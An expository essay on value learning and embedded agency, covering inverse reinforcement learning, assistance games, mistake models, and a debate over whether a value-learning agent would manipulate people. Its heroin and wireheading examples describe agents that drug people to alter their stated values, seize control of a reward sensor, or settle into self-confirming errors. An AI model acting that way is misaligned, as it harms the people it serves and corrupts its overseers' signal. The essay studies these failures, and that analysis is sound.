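# Embedded agency and value learning: why beliefs about human mistakes and beliefs about the world cannot be kept apart

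## Learning values from behaviour, and agents that are part of their world

Value learning is the attempt to build artificial agents that infer what people want from what they do, say or approve of, and that act on those inferences. Embedded agency is the study of agents that are physical parts of the world they reason about, as all people and real machines are. The two subjects are connected because the agent, the person whose wants it is learning, and everything that passes between them are parts of the same world. Yet most formal accounts of value learning keep one set of hypotheses about the person and another about the world, and assume that the two are independent.

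### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, works well when the reward is obvious. In chess, for example, a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1. It is much harder to decide what number to give a clean table or a scrambled egg, and a careless choice backfires. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites a textbook example of a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

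Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour given a reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set it out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Economists have long done something very similar under the name dynamic discrete choice, as Rawat and Rust explain in their survey of both fields, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million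 parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

Ng and Russell already recognised that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, so it fits every record of behaviour. Choosing among reward functions therefore requires something besides the data, such as a rule of thumb or a prior distribution over rewards.

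Passive observation has other drawbacks, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate with a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning. If the robot adopts the inferred reward as its own, it ends up trying to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. A harder problem is that someone making coffee efficiently is a poor teacher. A person who wanted the robot to learn would show it where the spare supplies are and what to do if the pot is left on the hotplate.

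Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which many later papers call the assistance game, is a game for two players, a human $H$ and a robot $R$. A transition function $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ gives the probability of the next world state from the current state and both players' actions. A reward parameter $\theta$ encodes what the human cares about. It stays constant, and only the human sees it. The starting state and $\theta$ are drawn from a distribution $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ that both players know, and both then receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. Because the robot's reward depends on a parameter it can't see, the robot benefits from watching the human and asking questions, and the human benefits from teaching it.

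In a small example of this teaching, a human needs paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$, between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$. The human gets the most immediate reward by making two staples, worth 1.02, against 1.00 for one of each. But a robot that sees two staples will infer that the human strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would be worth 50. In the best joint strategy, the human therefore makes one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, giving up a little immediate reward to inform the robot. A human who ignored the robot would make one of each only if $\theta$ were exactly 0.5.

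Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) still describe computing such strategies exactly as intractable in general, but their *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* identifies a class of games in which the robot can settle its uncertainty in a single step. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a version played over many rounds, with their performance measured against a fixed fraction of the best achievable reward.

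### Why the agent needs a mistake model

An agent could skip all this by imitating a person, but it would then do no better than that person. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that even with unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, nobody knows how to extract what the person wants. An agent built from a perfectly accurate model of the person would do exactly what the person would have done, errors included. To do better, the agent must know which parts of the behaviour serve the person's aims and which parts hinder them, which is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair". Rohin Shah, in *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, adds that if safe methods can only match human performance, economic pressure will favour unsafe methods that exceed it.

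The usual mistake model is Boltzmann rationality. Let $Q_\theta(s,a)$ be the total reward, present and expected future, of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The person then chooses $a$ with probability

$$P(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q_\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q_\theta(s,a')}}.$$

Better actions are likelier, and $\alpha$ sets how much likelier. Take a person choosing between coffee and tea, with value 1 for the preferred drink and 0 for the other, and let $\alpha = 2$. The preferred drink then has probability 0.88. A learner that starts out undecided and sees one coffee becomes 88 per cent confident that the person prefers coffee, and after a second coffee 98 per cent. With $\alpha = 0$ the choices are pure chance and carry no information. With $\alpha = -2$ the person systematically picks the worse option, and the same two coffees become strong evidence for tea. (Behaviour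 alone cannot rule out that last reading; the learner has to assume it away.)

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats this as the standard model. It is good enough for many purposes, but human errors are not evenly spread noise. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that represents daily smoking as a preference plus noise can predict the next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what the smoker values.

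Their own mistake model allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $d$ steps away shrinks by a factor $1/(1+kd)$. This discounting can make people's preferences inconsistent over time, so that they take \$100 today over \$110 tomorrow, yet prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30. In the test world, a figure walks around a grid looking for somewhere to eat. Over three episodes it ends up twice at a doughnut shop and once at a vegetarian café. A model without time inconsistency implies that the figure prefers doughnuts. The fuller model gives probability 0.59 to a preference for the café, because the pattern fits someone who sets out for the café and gives in when the doughnuts are close. The researchers also asked 120 people to explain similar walks, and temptation was the explanation they rated highest. This is some evidence that the model captures how people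 interpret one another's behaviour, but not that those interpretations are correct.

### The Bayesian set-up and its product prior

The full inference problem has three unknowns. Write $\theta$ for the reward parameter, $m$ for the mistake model and $w$ for the world model, meaning the dynamics of the environment. The data $D$ are a record of states and human actions. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta, m, w \mid D) \;\propto\; P(\theta, m, w)\,\prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, \theta, m, w)\; P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, w).$$

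The mistake model gives the term for $a_t$, which is the probability that a person with these wants and failings takes this action in this world. It includes $w$ because which actions are worth taking depends on what they lead to. The term for $s_{t+1}$ is the probability that the environment then moves to the state the learner saw next.

Nothing up to this point separates the person from the world, since $P(\theta, m, w)$ could be any joint distribution at all. The separation comes in with one further line:

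$$P(\theta, m, w) = P(\theta)\,P(m)\,P(w).$$

Let $h$ stand for the whole human model, which consists of wants, a mistake model and, where the theory allows for them, the person's beliefs. The most important part of the line is then the product prior, $P(h, w) = P(h)\,P(w)$, which means that $P(h \mid w) = P(h)$. If an agent learned the exact dynamics of its environment before it had watched anybody, its beliefs about the human would not change.

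Researchers seldom argue for this separation. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, separate the unknown preferences from the dynamics, which they take as known. $P(w)$ then puts all its weight on a single $w$, the transition terms cancel from the posterior, and the question of dependence does not arise. When the dynamics are unknown, the obvious approach is to add another factor. Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2014), in *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, report that the researchers who developed two earlier Bayesian methods expected to handle this case "by simply adding a prior distribution on the dynamics". An appendix to *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds such a prior and mentions in a parenthesis that the joint prior will be a product.

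Modellers also factor the prior within the human model. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) multiplies one prior for a shared reward by a separate prior for each person's proficiency, and Evans and colleagues give every component of their simulated person an independent uniform prior. This is convenient because a modeller can choose a prior over rewards without thinking about physics, and can swap in a new mistake model without changing anything else.

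Under a product prior, evidence can still connect variables that started out independent. In one of the cases that Evans and colleagues work through, the figure takes a roundabout route to the café, and a noodle shop on the map is closed. Perhaps the figure wanted noodles and did not know about the closure. After the walk, the model's beliefs about what the figure likes and what it knows depend on each other. If the figure was confident that the shop was open, it probably likes noodles a lot, and if it knew the shop was closed, the walk has no bearing on whether it likes noodles. The product prior excludes only connections that hold before any behaviour is observed.

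Some work departs from it. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) infers both the person's reward and their beliefs about the dynamics. A parameter $\lambda$ expresses how accurate the modeller expects those beliefs to be. The higher $\lambda$ is, the more the method favours human models whose beliefs fit the transitions that occurred. This ties the person's beliefs to the world, but the person remains a separate object that chooses actions and feeds them into the environment.

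### Alexei and Emmy

That picture of a chooser separate from its environment is much older than value learning. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses two characters to show the assumptions behind it.

Alexei plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing instead. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

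Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no function to feed inputs into, only an environment, and her own choice is one more fact about it. Her head is smaller than the world, so no exact model of the world fits inside. Demski and Garrabrant list four properties of agents like her. They

- have no well-defined input and output channels;
- are smaller than their environment;
- can reason about themselves and improve themselves;
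- consist of the same kind of parts as the environment.

The properties are connected. Emmy can change herself because she is made of parts. Because the world is much bigger than she is, it may contain a copy of her, and then it is unclear which outputs are hers.

Alexei has an exact mathematical counterpart in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideally intelligent agent. At step $k$, with a horizon at step $m$, AIXI takes the action

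$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \,[r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program for a universal computer $U$ and represents one hypothesis about the environment. The rightmost sum includes only programs that, given the agent's actions, output the observations $o$ and rewards $r$. Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. The alternating sums and maxima then cover everything that might happen and everything the agent might do, which gives the action with the highest expected total reward.

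The formula assumes that actions, observations and rewards cross a fixed boundary between agent and environment. The environment is a program that takes the agent's actions as input but does not contain the agent. The agent receives its reward from outside as a finished number. The formula also assumes that the agent can weigh every computable environment at once, which no computer can do. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls this incomputability the central difficulty. Hutter's retrospective, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), describes AIXI as "embedded" in an unknown environment, but in Demski and Garrabrant's sense it is the standard example of an agent that is not embedded. They call such agents dualistic, and another common name is Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter.

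### Realizability

AIXI's guarantees, like those of most Bayesian learners, depend on realizability, the assumption that the agent's prior gives the true environment (the one producing the observations) a probability above zero. Bayes' rule cannot raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) states that Bayesian agents such as AIXI typically "only function well if the true environment is in their hypothesis class".

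Unlike Alexei, Emmy cannot count on this, most plainly because she is smaller than her world. An exact model of her world would have to contain an exact model of Emmy and still have room for everything else. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalises this by describing the agent as an automaton that the environment's dynamics simulate within a finite part of the environment's state. Such an environment always has more capacity than any agent inside it.

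Even a learner with unlimited computing power can have trouble modelling other agents. AIXI considers only computable environments but is not itself computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that a world containing a second AIXI therefore lies outside the first one's hypothesis space.

Demski and Garrabrant grant that Emmy could still know the truth in compressed form, as a short list of physical laws and starting conditions. But she could not then work out most of what her correct hypothesis implies, and a Bayesian needs those implications to compare the hypothesis with what she sees.

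Without realizability, an agent's predictions still have a fairly good guarantee, but some other desirable properties do not. If the prior gives some hypothesis a weight of 1/1000, the agent's forecasts will never do worse than that hypothesis's by more than about ten bits in total, whether or not the hypothesis is true. Demski and Garrabrant list several properties that lack such a guarantee. The posterior may oscillate forever, probabilities may be badly calibrated, and estimates of latent variables (quantities the learner never observes directly) may be wrong.

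The swinging occurs with a fair coin if the learner considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 1/3 or that it is 2/3. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the 2/3 hypothesis, and each tail halves them. Over a long enough run of flips, the learner will become nearly certain of one false hypothesis, then of the other, and will keep switching between them indefinitely. In value learning, the reward parameter $\theta$ is a latent variable of this kind, so an agent can forecast a person's behaviour well and still misjudge what the person wants.

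CIRL follows Alexei's pattern, but with two players. The human and the robot each have a fixed list of actions, and $T$ takes their choices as inputs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the human a player, whereas earlier work had modelled the human as part of the environment, because only a player has a reason to teach. A real assistant and the person it assists are both in Emmy's position. Does $P(h, w) = P(h)\,P(w)$ still hold when the human that $h$ describes and the agent that holds the prior are both inside the world that $w$ describes?

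## Why a model of the human and a model of the world share facts

In general it does not, and the argument is short enough to set out in full.

1. A brain produces a person's choices, including the mistaken ones, and a brain is a physical object.
2. Whatever the agent does to a person, by means of a drug, a message or a redesigned website, takes effect through that same brain.
3. Some facts about brains therefore help to determine both how people go wrong and what the agent's actions lead to.
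4. An agent that is unsure of such a fact should revise its beliefs about people's mistakes when it learns the matching fact about the world. A product prior leaves no room for that revision.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that the two models share facts, which is easiest to check with an example. Suppose a drug makes people say they want more of it. The agent needs this fact in its world model to predict what will happen if it hands out the drug, and in its mistake model to avoid taking drugged people's requests at face value.

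Write $f$ for a fact of this kind. The prior then has the form

$$P(h, w) = \sum_f P(f)\,P(h \mid f)\,P(w \mid f).$$

The human model and the world model are dependent while $f$ is unknown, but they may well be independent once it is known. The factored models that come later are based on this conditional independence.

Suppose the agent gives probability 0.2 to the drug having this effect. Suppose also, for simplicity, that if the drug has the effect, drugged people's requests are worthless as evidence of what they want, and that otherwise their requests are reliable. Only two combinations are then possible, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. A product prior with the same separate probabilities gives some probability to all four combinations, including 0.16 to the impossible one in which the drug makes everybody ask for more and yet their requests are reliable. Now suppose the agent reads a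 clinical trial and becomes certain that the drug makes people ask for more. If its prior contains the shared fact, it stops trusting the requests, but if it has the product prior, it still believes with probability 0.8 that they are reliable.

Real drugs have similar effects. Dopamine agonists treat Parkinson's disease by imitating dopamine, one of the brain's chemical messengers. Turcano, Jacobson and colleagues (2024), in *Impulse control disorders and use of dopamine agonists in early onset Parkinson’s disease*, reviewed the records of 831 patients whose symptoms had begun by the age of 50. Of the 415 who took dopamine agonists, 60 developed compulsive gambling, shopping, eating, sexual behaviour or something similar. Doctors reduced the dose for 40 of those 60, and all 40 improved or recovered. The study has no comparison figure for patients who never took the drugs, but earlier research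 that it cites found a 2- to 3.5-fold increase in risk. The usual explanation is that the drugs bind readily to D3, a type of dopamine receptor that is common in the brain's limbic system. A learner that saw only a patient's gambling would infer a taste for gambling, but this fact about chemistry changes what the gambling reveals about the patient.

People can miss such a fact for years, even when the behaviour is visible. According to *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson’s disease*, researchers first published the connection in 2006, several years after doctors had begun prescribing the newer dopamine agonists. The reason for the delay is still unclear, but few patients mentioned the problem unprompted.

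Putting everything about brains into the human model, and leaving the world model to cover things like rocks and weather, would not keep the two separate. The world model could then no longer predict the results of the agent's actions when a person is involved, which for an assistant is nearly always. The agent would have to consult the human model to plan almost anything.

Much of the technical work avoids the issue by taking the environment's dynamics as known. *More Than Irrational* (2025), which explains some irrational behaviour as the result of imperfect memory, gives the true dynamics to both its simulated user and its inference method, and lists this among its limitations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) treats the person's reward, the person's beliefs about the dynamics, and the real dynamics as unknown, and notes that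 a wrong model of the dynamics can distort the estimate of the reward. But none of these unknowns describes how the learner's own actions affect the person.

### Four kinds of dependence

The human model and the world model can depend on each other in at least four ways, one of which is sharing facts. Distinguishing them matters because they arise for different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

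Because the model of the human and the model of the world share facts, the agent's beliefs about one depend on its beliefs about the other before it has watched anybody. This is true even if the agent only observes. The remedy is a better prior.

Even if the agent starts from a product prior, evidence that bears on both the human and the world makes its beliefs about the two dependent, as in the example of the roundabout walk past the closed noodle shop. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that a person may choose an action because they value the outcome highly or because they are too optimistic about getting it. Someone who crosses town for a 90 per cent chance of something worth 5 expects 4.5, and so does someone who crosses town for a 50 per cent chance of something worth 9, so an observer can't distinguish them by the walk alone. Steinhardt and Evans,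 in an essay on inverse reinforcement learning with wrong models, give the case of someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work. The person may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies different preferences. If the drug does work and the agent is wrong about it, the choice needs no special explanation.

Bayes' rule handles this coupling automatically if the agent keeps a joint posterior. Many methods instead estimate the dynamics first, freeze the estimate, and then fit a reward, which discards whatever the person's choices revealed about the dynamics. Even a full joint posterior has limits, since *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proves that behaviour alone does not determine a unique combination of reward and planning method.

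Causal influence concerns the person and not only the agent's beliefs about the person, so it would exist even if the agent were certain of every relevant fact. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care only about taking it. An agent could correctly identify people as the source of the values it is supposed to serve and still have a reason to hand out the drug, since people who want only that are easy to satisfy. To represent this, the human model needs a time index, with $h_{t+1}$ depending on $h_t$, on the agent's action and on $w$. CIRL cannot represent it because $\theta$ stays constant. John Wentworth's essay *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* traces the problem to the lack of a boundary between the AI and the people it learns from. Because they share a physical universe, nothing fundamental stops the AI from modifying those people, on purpose or by accident. The learning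 is riggable when the agent's choices can shift the conclusion it should expect to reach about values. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, by Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, analyses this property formally.

Mutual prediction arises because people act on what they expect the agent to do. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) addresses this in designing a robot that has to model people's beliefs about it. The paper's world model records which actions the robot has committed to choosing from, so two situations with different histories of commitments count as different states. People's expectations can matter even when they are about events that never happen. In Wentworth's example, a country doesn't launch its nuclear weapons because it expects the enemy to retaliate, so neither side launches. In mutual prediction, the fact that the human model and the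 world model share is the agent's own policy, which the agent is still choosing.

### One model or two

In September 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano argued about a case that raises most of these issues. Armstrong (2016) claimed in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* that a CIRL agent would try to manipulate what it learns. If the agent assumes that people are perfectly rational, and can predict and influence what they do, it can push a person into confirming whichever reward is easiest to maximise.

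Taylor objected in the comments that CIRL treats the person's utility function as a historical fact that the agent's later actions cannot change. In her example, an agent chooses whether to give a person heroin. Its prior is 40 per cent that the person likes heroin, which would give heroin a utility of 5, and 60 per cent that they dislike it, which would give it a utility of −5. Not giving heroin has a utility of 0 in both cases. After the agent acts, the person says whether they like heroin, and the agent assumes that this report is correct with probability 0.8, whether or not it gave them heroin.

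Giving the heroin then has an expected value of $0.4 \times 5 + 0.6 \times (-5) = -1$, and withholding it has an expected value of 0, so the agent withholds it. The agent also has no reason to give the drug as an experiment, since it expects the same information from the report either way.

Armstrong answered that he was allowing the agent to predict what giving the heroin would do. An agent that has read anything about heroin will expect a person to ask for more of it. Taylor then tried to reconstruct the model he had in mind, and her reconstruction has two parts. A predictive model $P$ forecasts what the person will do and what will happen in the world. A separate value model $Q$ consists of a prior over utility functions, $Q(U)$, and a mistake model, $Q(a^H \mid U, a^R)$, which gives the probability of the human's action $a^H$ for someone with utility function $U$ after the agent's action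 $a^R$. When the person acts, the agent updates its opinion of their utility function using $Q$ alone:

$$Q(U \mid a^H, a^R) = \frac{Q(U)\,Q(a^H \mid U, a^R)}{\sum_{U'} Q(U')\,Q(a^H \mid U', a^R)}.$$

But when the agent compares its own possible actions, it uses $P$ to forecast what the person will do. With $W$ for the resulting state of the world, the score of an action is

$$\text{score}(a^R) = \sum_{a^H} P(a^H \mid a^R) \sum_W P(W \mid a^H, a^R) \sum_U Q(U \mid a^H, a^R)\,U(W).$$

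But $Q$ also implies a forecast of what the human will do. Averaging its mistake model over its prior gives $Q(a^H \mid a^R) = \sum_U Q(U)\,Q(a^H \mid U, a^R)$, which need not equal $P(a^H \mid a^R)$. In the example, $Q$ gives a drugged person a probability of $0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.44$ of saying that they like heroin. $P$ gives a much higher figure because, unlike $Q$, it accounts for what heroin does to people.

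Taylor stopped at the formula, but her numbers are enough to calculate what it implies:

| What the drugged person says | Probability under $Q$ | Posterior that they like heroin | Expected value of the heroin |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I like it" | 0.44 | 0.73 | +2.27 |
| "I don't like it" | 0.56 | 0.14 | −3.57 |

If the agent uses $Q$ for its forecast as well, the two rows average to $0.44 \times 2.27 - 0.56 \times 3.57 = -1$, the same answer as before. Now suppose that under $P$, a drugged person is certain to report liking heroin. Then only the top row counts, the score is about +2.27, and the agent gives the drug. On these numbers, the agent gives heroin whenever the chance of a favourable report under $P$ is above about 61 per cent.

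The two-model agent violates conservation of expected evidence, a rule that every coherent Bayesian obeys. Under this rule, the average of the opinions you might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely you think each one is, must equal the opinion you hold now. With $Q$ alone, the average is $0.44 \times 0.73 + 0.56 \times 0.14 \approx 0.40$, which matches the prior. The two-model agent also starts at 0.40, but it knows that giving heroin will take it to 0.73, so it treats the drug as a way to make the favorable hypothesis true.

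Taylor thought that this model looked very strange, and as far as she knew nobody had proposed it as a good way to learn human values. A formula of the same shape had in fact appeared that May. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that learns a utility function from a reward signal which it is also able to tamper with. Its beliefs $B$ forecast states $s$ and observed rewards $r$, a separate distribution $C$ covers utility functions $u$, and the value of an action is

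$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r B(r \mid s) \sum_u C(u \mid s, r)\,u(s).$$

They do not recommend maximising this as it stands. They prove that an agent which does so behaves exactly like an ordinary reward maximiser, and so has a strong incentive to seize control of its reward sensor. According to $B$, a chess agent that has seized its sensor can be certain of observing the reward for a win. But if the agent doesn't know which positions are winning and there are three possible rewards, $C$ may give that reward a probability of only a third.

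Everitt and Hutter use the disagreement as a safeguard by permitting only actions after which $B$ and $C$ give the same probability to every reward. $V(a)$ then reduces to $\sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$, which does not contain the observed reward, so the agent gains nothing by tampering with it. The same rule would forbid the heroin in Taylor's example, where the probabilities are 1 and 0.44.

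The rule might also forbid much more. Suppose $P$ correctly predicts that nine in ten sober people will say they dislike heroin, while $Q$ implies that 56 per cent will. Then withholding the drug breaks the rule too, and the agent has no permitted action left. Everitt and Hutter assume that at least one permitted action always exists and that $B$ and $C$ agree wherever the agent has not tampered with anything. They leave open how to specify a $C$ that meets this second condition. In the human case, it requires a value model that already predicts undisturbed people as well as the predictive model does.

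### The single-model reply

Christiano advised using one model instead of two. In the usual Bayesian approach, the agent uses a single model both to interpret people and to plan. The person's values are a latent variable in that model. They are fixed before the agent does anything, and they help to cause what the person says and does. Christiano asked why the agent should not also plan with $Q$ if $Q$ is a predictive model. If $Q$ is a bad predictive model, adding $P$ does not seem to help much.

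Christiano also argued that a single-model agent will not try to manipulate anyone, however poor its model is. Suppose the agent could easily get a person to say that they like death. If it understands that its own action would produce the statement, then the statement is not evidence about the person's values, and the agent has no reason to produce it. If it does not understand this, it will not expect its action to change what the person says, so it still has no reason to act. Christiano could find no case in between. Taylor's two-model agent is such a case, because $P$ includes the agent's influence on the report and $Q$ does not, but this requires the agent to hold contradictory beliefs.

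An essay by Christiano on Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects, shows that planning with one model has benefits beyond avoiding manipulation. In its example, a robot is 60 per cent confident that its user wants a parcel delivered to their home and 40 per cent confident that they want it at the office. The right address is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. If the robot pursues its current best guess, it will take a detour to avoid the user, who might redirect the parcel to the office. If it plans with a joint distribution over what it will observe and what the user wants, it calculates that guessing is worth 0.6 and that meeting the user first is worth close to 1, so it looks for the user.

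However, I would not assume that an agent is safe just because it has no plan to manipulate. Taylor herself agreed that an agent that had already given someone heroin would take the person's enthusiasm as confirmation.

On her numbers, a favourable report raises the value of a second dose to +2.27, so an agent that would never start giving heroin would not stop once it had started. *CIRL Wireheading*, a post from 2017, describes a similar trap caused by faulty sensors. An agent moves between two states and sees its supervisor's actions correctly in only one of them. In the other, the supervisor tries to leave, but the agent's sensors record a different action. The agent has no reason to suspect its sensors, so it concludes that the supervisor prefers the faulty state. After an initial period of learning, it stays there for good, without ever having planned to deceive itself.

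### A rational human who likes being forced

Armstrong did not accept Taylor's reconstruction. He replied that $P$ and $Q$ need not contradict each other if the utility functions in $Q$ are flexible enough. For example, $Q$ might include the assumption that people always do what is best by their own lights, and $P$ might include the prediction that a person will seek out more heroin if the agent forces it on them and will avoid it otherwise. Both are correct about someone who likes heroin only if somebody forces it on them. The condition can be any fact that is true exactly when the agent forces the heroin on them, even one that doesn't mention the agent. Similarly, if someone at gunpoint says they are perfectly happy, a sensible model implies that they are lying, while a model of people as perfectly rational implies that they enjoy having a gun pointed at them.

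Armstrong's follow-up post, *Heroin model*, works this out with a single joint prior and a utility function that the agent treats as fixed, as Taylor and Christiano had asked. The agent either forces heroin on a person or leaves them alone. If forced to take heroin, the person will desperately seek more; if left alone, they will mildly avoid it. The agent assumes that the person is rational and starts out more than 90 per cent confident that heroin is bad for them. At first, forcing heroin on the person has an expected utility below −1.15 and leaving them alone has one above 1.15, so the agent leaves them alone.

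Then the agent learns how people really react. If the person is rational, only one utility function on its list fits this behaviour, and it describes someone who strongly likes heroin if forced to take it and mildly dislikes it otherwise. Under that function, forcing heroin on the person is worth 2 and leaving them alone is worth 1. Learning more about human behaviour therefore makes the agent act worse, because it now forces the person to take heroin.

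The error is in the mistake model. A better one would include the fact that forced heroin makes people seek heroin whatever they wanted before. The craving would then not be evidence about their values, and the agent would still believe that heroin is bad. Similarly, in Taylor's example, if the mistake model implies that a drugged person will report liking heroin whatever their values, the posterior stays at 40 per cent and the score stays at −1, however accurately the agent predicts the report.

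A commenter found a gap in Armstrong's calculation. The person does not choose whether the agent forces heroin on them, so their behaviour cannot reveal how they compare the two situations. If 1000 were subtracted from the utility of everything that happens after forced heroin, a rational person would act the same way, but forcing it would be worth −998 and the agent would leave the person alone. The agent's prior alone determines which of these functions it settles on. If the condition is instead a side fact that the person can influence, their behaviour is informative, because a rational person who preferred life with that fact would try to bring it about. Armstrong replied that the strength of the craving is evidence of a high reward. The commenter asked why it was not equally good evidence of misery without the drug.

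So Armstrong has shown that a single-model agent with a prior that looks harmless can manipulate people without any contradiction between its predictions and its values. He has not shown that such agents generally will. Taylor and Christiano are right that the two-model agent is incoherent and that a coherent agent has no motive, by its own standards, to manufacture evidence. But Armstrong was worried about those standards, and coherence does not supply the missing fact about heroin.

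Christiano thought a good single model seemed very hard to construct, and he was sceptical that it would be possible, but he thought a separate value model looked no easier. Steinhardt and Evans give one reason for the difficulty. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model on which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of their actions correctly. A model that includes the real goal but gets some detail of the plan wrong may well do worse. Training a model to predict behaviour can therefore favour a model that is wrong about the person's values.

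In Armstrong's example, the model of a rational person and the model of an overwritten one fit the same behaviour perfectly, so prediction cannot help an agent choose between them. A comment under his post points out that someone given a single sock will look for another, much as someone forced to take heroin looks for more, yet nobody would call giving the sock manipulation. Heroin and a sock affect the brain differently, and an agent could learn how from pharmacology without watching anyone make choices. An agent with a product prior could learn all of this and still interpret the craving in the same way as the search for a second sock. An agent whose prior connected its models of the human and the world could do better, but it would still need some basis for counting the craving as a mistake and the wish for a second sock as a preference, which facts about receptors do not provide by themselves.

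## Separating what people want from what they get wrong

A record of someone's choices does not show which of them were mistakes. Suppose a woman walks to work past a shallow pond. In summer the pond dries out and she cuts straight across. In winter the ice is thick enough to walk on safely, but she goes the long way round. She may enjoy the longer walk, she may want to save time but go round out of habit, or she may wrongly believe that the ice is thin. She takes the same route in each case, but what would help her differs. If she enjoys the walk, an assistant should leave her alone, and if she is wrong about the ice, it should tell her how thick it is.

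### Any reward can explain any behaviour

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot settle such questions. They call the mistake model a planner. It is a function $p$ that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy $\pi$, a rule giving an action for every situation. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, bias and confusion. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

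Their agent knows the environment's dynamics exactly. It also knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up, so it has nothing left to learn by watching. The theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that $p(R) = \pi$. To prove this, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward it receives.

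For the woman at the pond, at least five pairs fit perfectly:

| Planner | Reward | Best for her in summer | Best for her in winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational: takes the route with the higher reward | 1 for each thing she does, 0 for the alternatives | Across | Round |
| Fully anti-rational: takes the route with the lower reward | −1 for each thing she does, 0 for the alternatives | Round | Across |
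| Fixed: crosses in summer and goes round in winter, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | No preference | No preference |
| Afraid of ice: takes the better route in summer, always goes round in winter | 1 for crossing, 0 for going round | Across | Across |
| The reverse: takes the worse route in summer, always goes round in winter | −1 for crossing, 0 for going round | Round | Round |

Most people would choose the explanation that she is afraid of ice. The rational, anti-rational and fixed planners give what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs, which exist for any policy. All five explanations make the same predictions, but the four with a non-zero reward each recommend a different one of the four possible combinations of routes.

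The possible harm is also large. Whatever the agent does, its regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) is at least half the worst possible regret under some reward function it cannot rule out. The older ambiguity that Ng and Russell recognised is milder, because watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments removes most of it. Adding environments may not help if the person is irrational.

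In Bayesian terms, the probability of a policy given a reward is $P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$. This probability depends on $P(p)$, the prior over mistake models, which we cannot infer from behaviour. Planning with a single coherent model, as Christiano advised, does not give us that prior either.

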